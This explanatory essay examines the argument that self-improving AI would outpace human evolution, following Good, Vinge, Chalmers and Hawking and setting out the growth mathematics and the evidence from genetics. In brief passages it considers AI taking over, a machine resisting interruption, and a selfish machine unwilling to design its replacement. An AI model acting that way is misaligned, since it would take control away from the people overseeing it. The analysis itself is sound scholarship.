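# The argument that self-improving AI would outpace human evolution, and the public warnings of 2014 and 2015

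## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that an artificial intelligence able to match people would go on to improve its own design faster and faster. He added that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded," as the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported. His remark summarizes an older argument whose central idea is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, until they far exceed human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965.

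Spelled out, Hawking's reasoning needs four premises:

1. Machines will become better than people at designing AI.
2. Each improvement will make the next come as soon or sooner.
3. The gains will extend across domains, beyond the task of designing AI.
4. Humans cannot raise their own abilities at a comparable speed.

If all four are true, machines will soon far surpass humans. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. Machines might design AI better than any engineer and still find each new improvement harder than the last, or they might become superb programmers but remain mediocre at diplomacy.

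The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the best-known formal version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He divides it differently, with one premise for each stage: there will be human-level AI, then AI above the human level, then AI far above it. He qualifies each premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought that unwillingness and active prevention were the most likely things to stop an intelligence explosion. The four premises above assume the same condition without stating it. They concern what machines could do if people and the machines themselves let the process continue.

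### Human-level AI, superintelligence and takeoff

Hawking's term "full artificial intelligence" refers to what most writers call human-level AI, which matches people across most intellectual tasks. Writers differ on the exact threshold. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller asked experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* keeps this wording. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the threshold at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models are.

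Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Writers disagree about how large the gap must be. Chalmers required one at least as wide as the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go but can do nothing else meets neither definition.

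Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Governments would have time to notice and respond to a takeoff that lasted thirty years, but almost no time if it lasted a few weeks.

Premise 1 deliberately mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. As Chalmers pointed out, a system well below the human level overall could in principle start the process if it were good enough at designing its successors. Genewein and colleagues argue that machines no better than people at AI research could still speed it up, because a company can run many copies of them at high speed.

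### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement in AI usually means that an AI system, or a group of them, does the research or engineering that makes AI more capable. The term is broader than a program editing its own code. Genewein and colleagues note that the "self" is purely structural, so a model that helps to build a different, later model qualifies. Self-improvement is recursive when each gain helps to produce the next.

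Even so, the label covers very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research literature, reports that people apply it to models that revise an answer before giving it, models that train on text they have produced, software agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that do AI research on their own. Autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion, but revising an answer could not do so by itself, because it leaves the model unchanged. The broadest term in use is "AI R&D automation". In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, from coding assistants upwards.

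A loop of this kind need not speed up. It may run into diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the one before. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% rise in intelligence that leads to a 5% rise in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains level off about 21% above the starting point. If each 10% gain led to another 10% gain, twenty-five generations would multiply the starting value more than tenfold. This second case assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but found the thesis plausible. He argued that a fairly small difference in human ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether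 someone designs a computer or nothing important.

So premise 1 can be true for years before premise 2 is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. No particular level of intelligence marks that point, since a less able system in a young field may pass it while a very able one in a field that has run out of easy discoveries may not. Specialists also disagree about where AI research stands. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop of AI companies, academics and officials, found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau as AI did more of the research.

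### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The words "as soon or sooner" in premise 2 cover two kinds of growth. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals grows exponentially. One that doubles at ever shorter intervals, each a fixed fraction of the last, grows hyperbolically, and mathematically it becomes infinite in a finite time.

Chalmers quotes an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, but the researchers are AIs that run on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the two years of work needed for the second doubling take only one year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years.

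| Years elapsed | Exponential (every doubling takes 2 years) | Hyperbolic (every doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

The formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed, gives every figure in the right-hand column. The percentage growth per year stays constant in the exponential case but rises in proportion to the quantity itself in the hyperbolic case.

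Nothing physical reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to bend such a curve into an S well before the critical date, though nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. Hawking's conclusion does not depend on infinite growth, because steady doubling every two years gives a factor of about a thousand in twenty years, which is enough if human abilities stay roughly the same.

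It is harder to say what doubles. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re*, a reply to Yudkowsky on a mailing list for futurists, objected at once that computer power is not the same as smartness, and the objection still has force. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months. But if every equal step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, this exponential growth produces only linear progress. The result also depends on the scale chosen, since, as Chalmers concedes, any measure of intelligence that explodes can be rescaled (by taking a logarithm, for example) into one that does not. Nor does fast exponential growth prove self-improvement, because human engineers with growing budgets can produce it, as they did for most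 of the past decade.

### From designing AI to everything else

People care about an intelligence explosion because of what it would do to science, war, politics and wealth. Premise 3 connects these effects to the narrow skill of building AI. Chalmers separates a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the other capacities people care about, and asks how closely they rise together. He thought the link was more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and he expected intelligence to correlate more closely with calculation than with wisdom. Abilities correlate in humans, but this is weak evidence that they will in machines.

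He also offered a partial fix, in which the machine that excels at design need not be good at negotiation, for example, as long as it can build another machine that is. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, but it assumes that a designer can tell a good negotiator from a bad one. There is no test of a peace treaty comparable to running a program to see whether it works.

### Genetic and cultural change

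Biological evolution is change in a population's genes over generations. Genes pass only from parents to children, and new variants arise by chance, so the pace depends on how quickly a species breeds. A human generation takes about twenty years. Culture, meaning the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another, doesn't have these limits, because people can improve an invention on purpose and then pass it on to anyone.

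Anthropologists had long assumed that culture therefore changes faster, and the archaeologist Charles Perreault (2012) tested this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*. He compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as the length of stone points and the diameter of clay pipe stems, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. Both kinds of change look faster over short periods, because reversals cancel out over long ones, so he compared them over equal periods. Over one year, the typical change was 1.4% for animals and 2.2% for artefacts. Over a thousand years, it was about 6% for animals and 42% for artefacts. Artefact measurements are a poor proxy for human ability, but it is clear enough that the artefacts changed faster than the animals.

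It also exposes a weakness in Hawking's sentence, which compares machines with the slower of the two ways in which humans change. Genewein and colleagues credit culture, far more than genes, with the recent growth of human abilities, so a defender of premise 4 has to show that human culture would fall behind as well. The best reason to think it would is that each person starts from nothing and learns slowly through speech and reading, whereas an operator can copy a trained AI system whole, including its memory, as many times as the hardware allows. But humans can use the new machines too, so human performance would also rise as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues accept this but expect AI to gain disproportionately from faster computers.

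People might also try to change their own biology. In remarks reported in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, Hawking said in December 2014 that genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show any benefit, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. Twelve such doublings fit into 18 years, a 4,096-fold increase. Hanson's objection applies to this figure because it measures hardware. Chalmers also considered drugs, surgery and brain implants, and suspected that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would eventually be limited by the speed of living tissue.

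### Superseded or destroyed

Hawking also told the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race. The four premises imply only that machines would become much more capable than people. Whether people would then survive or prosper depends on the machines' goals. Chalmers likewise held that in a world with superintelligence, events may largely follow from what the superintelligence values. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that nobody could know whether such machines would help humanity without limit, ignore and sideline it, or conceivably destroy it. An argument for extinction therefore needs a further premise, that the machines would pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

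Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but without any real influence over the future. The word "superseded" fits disempowerment best. Extinction is much harder to establish. People live all over the planet in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts it must explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would fail everywhere. A system could do great harm without being hostile if its goal were badly specified, or if it resisted interruption because interruption would hinder its task.

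### AI in 2014

The AI systems of the time were far from this, and none could do the work of an AI researcher. In May 2014, Hawking and three fellow scientists listed the recent landmarks in an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*: self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. The self-driving cars were prototypes. The software that helped Hawking write learned his habits and suggested his next word. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies present-day AI, had drawn wide attention only in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Google bought the start-up DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to the Financial Times.

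Experts at the time thought human-level AI was decades away. The median respondent to Bostrom and Müller's survey gave it a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, though only 31% of those invited replied, according to AI Impacts. Few expected a sudden takeoff. In the results posted online by PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that the arrival of such machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

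## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good (1916–2009), the son of Polish-Jewish immigrants, grew up in London, took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) recounts that he worked there with Alan Turing and drew on the code-breaking when he later helped to found modern Bayesian statistics. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he also helped to design the second version of Colossus, an electronic code-breaking computer, and produced more than half the theory for its use. At the end of the 1950s he spent a few weeks at IBM as a consultant, evaluating the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

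Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this remark alongside a 1959 paper in which Good first described how this might happen. Good named the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that paper is about the brain, and the argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph. Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding human thought better, so he proposed a theory of how groups of nerve cells represent meaning. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess about where the field would go.

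### The argument step by step

Chalmers quotes the paragraph, as do most later writers on the subject. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

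Good doesn't say what the machines in step 3 would be better than, but Chalmers does. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then it is one of the machines people can design. A better designer than any human can improve on the best of those machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. That successor is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it.

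Good meant less by "explosion" than the word later came to suggest. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". In the route he described, the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

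### Where "unquestionably" fails

Good's definition already contains part of his conclusion, because a machine that far surpasses everyone has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. The conclusion depends on an explosion only if the first machine is just slightly better than people, and for such a machine step 3 is less secure than it looks. Good compares the machine with "any man", but teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes each engineer may not outdo all of them together. His 1962 essay offers a partial reply, that machines could exchange information without the slow medium of speech and so act as one. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the argument.

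The larger gap lies between steps 3 and 4. Under step 3, each machine is better than the one before, but the improvement can be of any size and take any length of time. The series of shrinking gains described earlier therefore satisfies step 3 at every generation and still stalls.

In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers reported that a teacher in the audience at one of his talks had exposed the problem with a parallel argument. Suppose a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit in any case. Machine design may well differ from teaching in both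 respects, but since the two arguments have the same form, the difference has to come from facts about machine design.

### Survival, docility and a date

Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads this as a response to the Cold War. In his account, Good believed that only better thinking could solve human problems such as the nuclear arms race. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

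Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this warning, as Chalmers's does. The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it before they had any other means of control. In 1962 Good had wanted a single such machine under the United Nations, and had guessed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to merge. He had also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

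Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, he hoped that "specially bred men and women" would bring about an explosion in science, but he didn't address how many generations the breeding would take.

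### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument for a runaway growth in machine intelligence, but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He called the runaway a singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

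Vinge compared the change to the earlier one from animals to humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can imagine the outcome of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be ahead of humans by a comparable margin. Hawking drew a similar contrast between machines and biological evolution, but Vinge held that humans had escaped the pace of natural selection long ago. He also thought that people working closely with computers might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, which counts against premise 4 in its simplest form.

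He wrote only briefly about the speed of the process, saying he saw "no reason" why faster progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. This shifts the burden of proof to doubters and does not fill the gap in Good's argument.

Vinge forecast that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Deep Dive* (2023), a look back at the essay, pointed out that the thirty years had run out. At the close of 2026, the human era has not ended. In the body of the essay, Vinge also predicted that such an intelligence would be created within the thirty years. This did not happen in the general sense he intended, although AI systems now surpass people at many separate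 tasks, and his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. His forecast of the means alone may still prove correct if the large neural networks of 2023 turn out to have been those means.

Missed dates are a reason to doubt the forecasters' timing, and therefore confident versions of premise 1, but not the argument's conditional claim that an intelligence explosion will follow if machines become better designers than people.

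### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers took the dates out of the centre of the argument. He labelled his three stages AI (human-level), AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and AI++ (superintelligence), and attached a loose time limit to each premise:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

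Chalmers offers two main arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker, and Chalmers came to give it a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argue that any species able to ask whether intelligence evolves easily must descend from a line in which it evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is poor evidence that it does so easily.

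The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, he notes, doing it better doesn't produce smarter children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

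Chalmers's third premise repairs Good's argument by preventing the gains in intelligence from shrinking towards nothing. Chalmers defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and requires every later system to exceed its own creator by at least δ. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller increases would converge on a limit, and Chalmers replied that the definition of δ rules out such a series. The reply is correct, but someone now has to show that each system could build a successor that much better.

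Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles stop improvement itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if skill at design improves while the abilities people care about do not. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters described earlier. Chalmers finds a limit near the human level hard to believe, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently stopped just short of the maximum.

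He also argues that even if designs could not be improved further, greater speed and numbers might do almost as well, and that a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human. Vinge had already seen the difficulty with this when he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

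### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. A simple formula shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose human designers have intelligence 1 and a designer of intelligence *x* can build a machine of intelligence 1.1 × *x*ʳ. For any positive *r*, people can build a machine 10% better than themselves and a better designer builds a better machine, so Good's step 3 holds. The proportionality thesis is true only when *r* is at least 1.

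| Value of *r* | What happens over the generations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Intelligence levels off at 1.21 |
| 0.9 | Intelligence levels off at about 2.6 |
| 1 | Each generation gains 10%; the 49th passes 100 |
| 1.1 | The percentage gains grow; the 19th generation passes 100 |

The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible mark, which would take forty-nine generations at 10% a step. But the thesis has to hold almost exactly, since if *r* is 0.9, intelligence never reaches three times the human level. The difference would be hard to see in early results, because after three generations intelligence would be 1.33 times the human level if *r* is 1 and 1.29 times if *r* is 0.9.

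The formula also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about twenty-five years at six months each, but nearly two and a half centuries at five years each. Chalmers justifies the word "soon" by separately assuming that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### What the thesis would need as support

The argument first requires a scale for measuring intelligence. "Proportionate" has no meaning if tests can only rank systems, because a ranking can't show whether one gain equals another. The scale also has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, or an explosion on it might be of no interest.

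The argument would also need evidence of how a designer's ability affects the quality of the design. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains the usual way is easier. Good answered, in a passage Barrat quotes, that for double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. If so, the returns would be enormous, but he was guessing. Chalmers's example, the contrast between Turing and an average person, has a different defect. It compares two people facing the same problems at the same time, whereas each generation of machines would face the problems the previous one had failed to solve.

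Those problems tend to get harder. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives this as a main reason for rejecting the idea. He cites an economic study that found research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual rate only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. AI research also uses up its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which can only be done once.

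The semiconductor case can also support the other side, because it shows that enough extra effort can offset falling productivity, and AI might supply that effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, allowing for ideas becoming scarcer and researchers duplicating one another's work. In its conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. However, the analysis concerns technology in general and starts from machines that have already reached human parity.

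Good's step 2 implicitly requires experiments as well as thinking. Designing a machine is an intellectual activity, but the design must then be tested, and in AI the tests use large amounts of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if extra thinking can't substitute for extra experiments, self-improvement fizzles out however good the thinking becomes.

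Chalmers said in 2012 that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the twenty-six contributions to a symposium on his article had focused on it. Yudkowsky took it up in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), comparing the question with whether a nuclear pile sustains its own reaction. Economists' models have since replaced intelligence with quantities that are easier to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three responses exceeds 1: the response of technology to research effort, of research effort to AI's capabilities, and of capabilities to technology. For the AI company Anthropic, the condition would hold if moving from its model Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A rough calculation based on the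 previous two years of progress put the actual returns below that threshold.

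## Hawking's comparison of genes, books and computers, 1996 to 2001

Unlike Good and Vinge, who started from machines, Hawking (1996) started from genes in his public lecture *Life in the Universe*. He treated evolution as a build-up of information, which he measured in bits so that he could compare DNA and books on a single scale. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Over the next five years he added computers to the comparison.

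### Genes and books in bits

Human DNA contains about three billion nucleic acids, the chemical letters of the genetic code. There are four kinds of letter, so each can hold two bits, and the whole sequence can hold about six billion bits. Hawking thought much of it was redundant or inactive, and estimated the useful part at about 100 million bits. A paperback novel might contain two million bits, so the useful DNA in a human is equivalent to fifty Mills & Boon romances. A major national library, with five million books, holds ten trillion bits, a hundred thousand times as much as the useful DNA.

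The difference in speed is far greater. Humans took several million years to evolve from apes, and Hawking estimated that a few million useful bits of DNA changed in that time, or about one bit a year. Publishers were bringing out about 50,000 new books in English a year, which comes to 100 billion bits at two million bits each. Hawking called the great majority of this garbage, and claimed only that useful information accumulates millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA. Even a ratio of one million assumes that all but one part in 100,000 of the new text is worthless.

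The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the one for genes counts changes that spread through a species and lasted, while the one for books counts everything in print, including repetition. Bits also measure length, not importance. A change to a single letter of DNA can cause a fatal disease, while a hundred pages of a novel can add nothing important. But these corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap between the rates, and Hawking's argument depended only on the gap's rough size.

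### Three phases of evolution

Hawking divided the history of life by how information passes from one generation to the next. In the Darwinian phase, which lasted about three and a half billion years, natural selection worked on random mutations. Language, and especially writing, then began what he called the external transmission phase, roughly the last ten thousand years. He thought it too narrow to reserve the word "evolution" for genes, as some people would. He argued that modern people differ from cave dwellers in their accumulated knowledge, though they may be no stronger or inherently more intelligent.

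Hawking thought the third phase, self-design, was only beginning. People would rewrite their own DNA, starting with single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Within the next century, they would learn to modify intelligence and aggression, which probably depend on many genes. He expected governments to ban such changes and some people to make them anyway. Unimproved humans wouldn't be able to compete, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". A race of self-designing beings would replace them, "improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate".

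The phrase that Hawking used about AI in 2014 first described genetically engineered people. He brought machines into the 1996 lecture later and for a different reason, which was that living things die too soon to travel between stars. People would instead send machines that could mine a planet and build more machines. Hawking added that this mechanical life could also design itself, and might eventually replace life based on DNA.

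Hawking gave no reason why the rate of improvement should keep increasing. It is hard to think of one for genetic engineering, because each generation has to grow up before anyone can see how the changes turned out. Later rounds might bring larger gains, but they could hardly come sooner. The idea of an ever-increasing rate fits machines better, because they don't have to grow up.

Hawking moved closer to the argument about AI in a White House lecture, which Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998) dates to 6 March 1998. In *Science in the Next Millennium*, he reasoned that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently. Such computers could "presumably" design others of even greater complexity and intelligence, which is Good's third step stated more cautiously. Hawking expected little of this to happen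 within a hundred years.

### Eighteen years and eighteen months

By 2001 Hawking sounded more urgent. The German magazine Focus asked him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race were the more likely successor to humankind. News agencies and newspapers translated his answer back into English, and most of them reported it as a call for genetic engineering. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) said that humans would have to improve their genes to compete with AI. The Independent led with the same point. In the Observer, Paton Walsh (2001), in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, also wrote that computers were doubling their performance every month. At that pace, performance would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ in 18 years. IT World Canada, by contrast, kept both figures Hawking had given.

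The website KurzweilAI.net, which had also carried the story, then asked Hawking for his original words. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published them. Hawking had written that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he urgently recommended connecting brains directly to computers. *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001) printed the same answer in the Daily Telegraph a month later.

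AP quoted Hawking as saying that people should take the genetic road if they want biological systems to stay superior to electronic ones. Angelica blamed the double translation, but Hawking had expressed a similar idea in his White House lecture, where he said that the human race needed greater complexity "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". In the same lecture, however, he expressly declined to advocate human genetic engineering, though he thought it likely to happen whether anyone wanted it or not.

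Hawking used the same two figures again in 2014. They imply that computing speed would double twelve times before the first engineered children came of age, making computers 4,096 times as fast as when those children were born. His lectures also give enough figures to compare this change with other kinds.

| What changes | Hawking's rate | Change over 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information in human DNA | One bit a year | 18 bits in 100 million |
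| Books in a national library of 5 million | 50,000 new English titles a year | Up 18% |
| Number of scientific articles | Doubles in 40 years or less | Up 37% or more |
| Speed and memory of computers | Double every 18 months | 4,096 times as great |

The comparison between 18 years and 18 months is loose, because 18 months is the time computers take to double their performance, while 18 years is the wait to see the effects of a genetic change. Hawking didn't estimate how much a generation of engineered children would improve on their parents.

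The last row of the table also describes hardware, so Hanson's objection applies to it. A payroll program that runs 4,096 times as fast is still a payroll program. Hawking understood this, and said in 1998 that computers had the advantage of speed but showed no sign of intelligence, being less complex than the brain of an earthworm. He relied on Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of the chip-maker Intel that computers keep doubling in speed and complexity. He accepted that this growth would eventually have to end, but expected it to last until computers were about as complex as the human brain.

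Even then, someone would have to work out how to organise all that complexity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who ran the website, essentially agreed with Hawking about the acceleration of machine intelligence. But Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, attributed it to a growing understanding of how the brain produces intelligence as well as to growth in computing. Engineers later got much further by training large neural networks than by copying the brain in detail. For this they needed the training methods as well as fast hardware.

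### Knowledge and the brains that use it

The rest of Hawking's lecture shows that humans can improve without genetic change, since human knowledge grew enormously in ten thousand years while, in his view, human DNA stood still. The first row of the table is therefore not enough to establish premise 4, that humans cannot keep pace.

Hawking noted, however, that the brains using this knowledge still evolve at the Darwinian pace, over hundreds of thousands of years. He said that a man in the eighteenth century was supposed to have read every book. By 1996, someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to read a national library, and publishers, at 50,000 titles a year, would add 750 million more in that time. People therefore have to specialise in narrower and narrower fields. Hawking expected this to become a major limitation, and was certain that knowledge could not keep growing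 exponentially for long.

The bottleneck is real for any one person, but science is the work of many people. A chemist only needs to find and read the work relevant to their problem, and specialisation has let humans accumulate all this knowledge with unchanged brains. But it also makes combining ideas from two distant fields harder, because fewer and fewer people know both. Machines have an advantage here, since present-day language models train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

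Measured mental ability can also rise without genetic change. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Natural selection could not have caused so large a change in so few generations. Researchers have suggested better nutrition as a cause, and contributors to the guide's discussion added less exposure to lead and smaller families. The rise may be ending, and nobody knows how much of it reflects greater ability outside the test room.

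By Hawking's figures, culture also advances more slowly than computers, since the number of scientific articles rises by about 37% while hardware improves 4,096-fold. But the number of articles is a poor measure of human ability, just as processor speed is a poor measure of machine intelligence. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much ability improves with faster hardware and better methods, and growth rates alone can't establish that. Hawking's comparison shows only that humans would fall behind if they had to rely on inherited change.

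### Selection over the last ten thousand years

Hawking said in 1996 that biological evolution had caused no detectable change in human DNA during the ten thousand years of recorded history. This was a fair description of the evidence at the time, because nobody could yet read ancient genomes in large numbers. The first search for selection across ancient genomes, in 2015, found 12 places in the genome that selection had affected.

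Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found far more directional selection. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether its frequency moved steadily in one direction, beyond what the people's ancestry would predict. They identified 479 places in the genome where the probability of such selection was above 99%, and estimated that there had been at least 3,800 episodes of selection overall. The variant for blood type B rose from almost zero to about 10% of the copies of the gene in the population over 6,000 years. Selection on immune traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people lived in larger groups and closer to their animals.

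Hawking was wrong that DNA had stood still, but his estimate of one bit a year holds up surprisingly well. If 3,800 episodes of selection fell within ten thousand years, one occurred every two or three years on average, although most were partial shifts in frequency, not complete replacements. Each episode was also slow. Among the clearest signals, the median advantage was 0.86% per generation. A rare variant with that advantage takes about eighty generations to double its frequency, or some 1,600 years if a generation lasts twenty years, which is about a thousand times Hawking's doubling time for computers.

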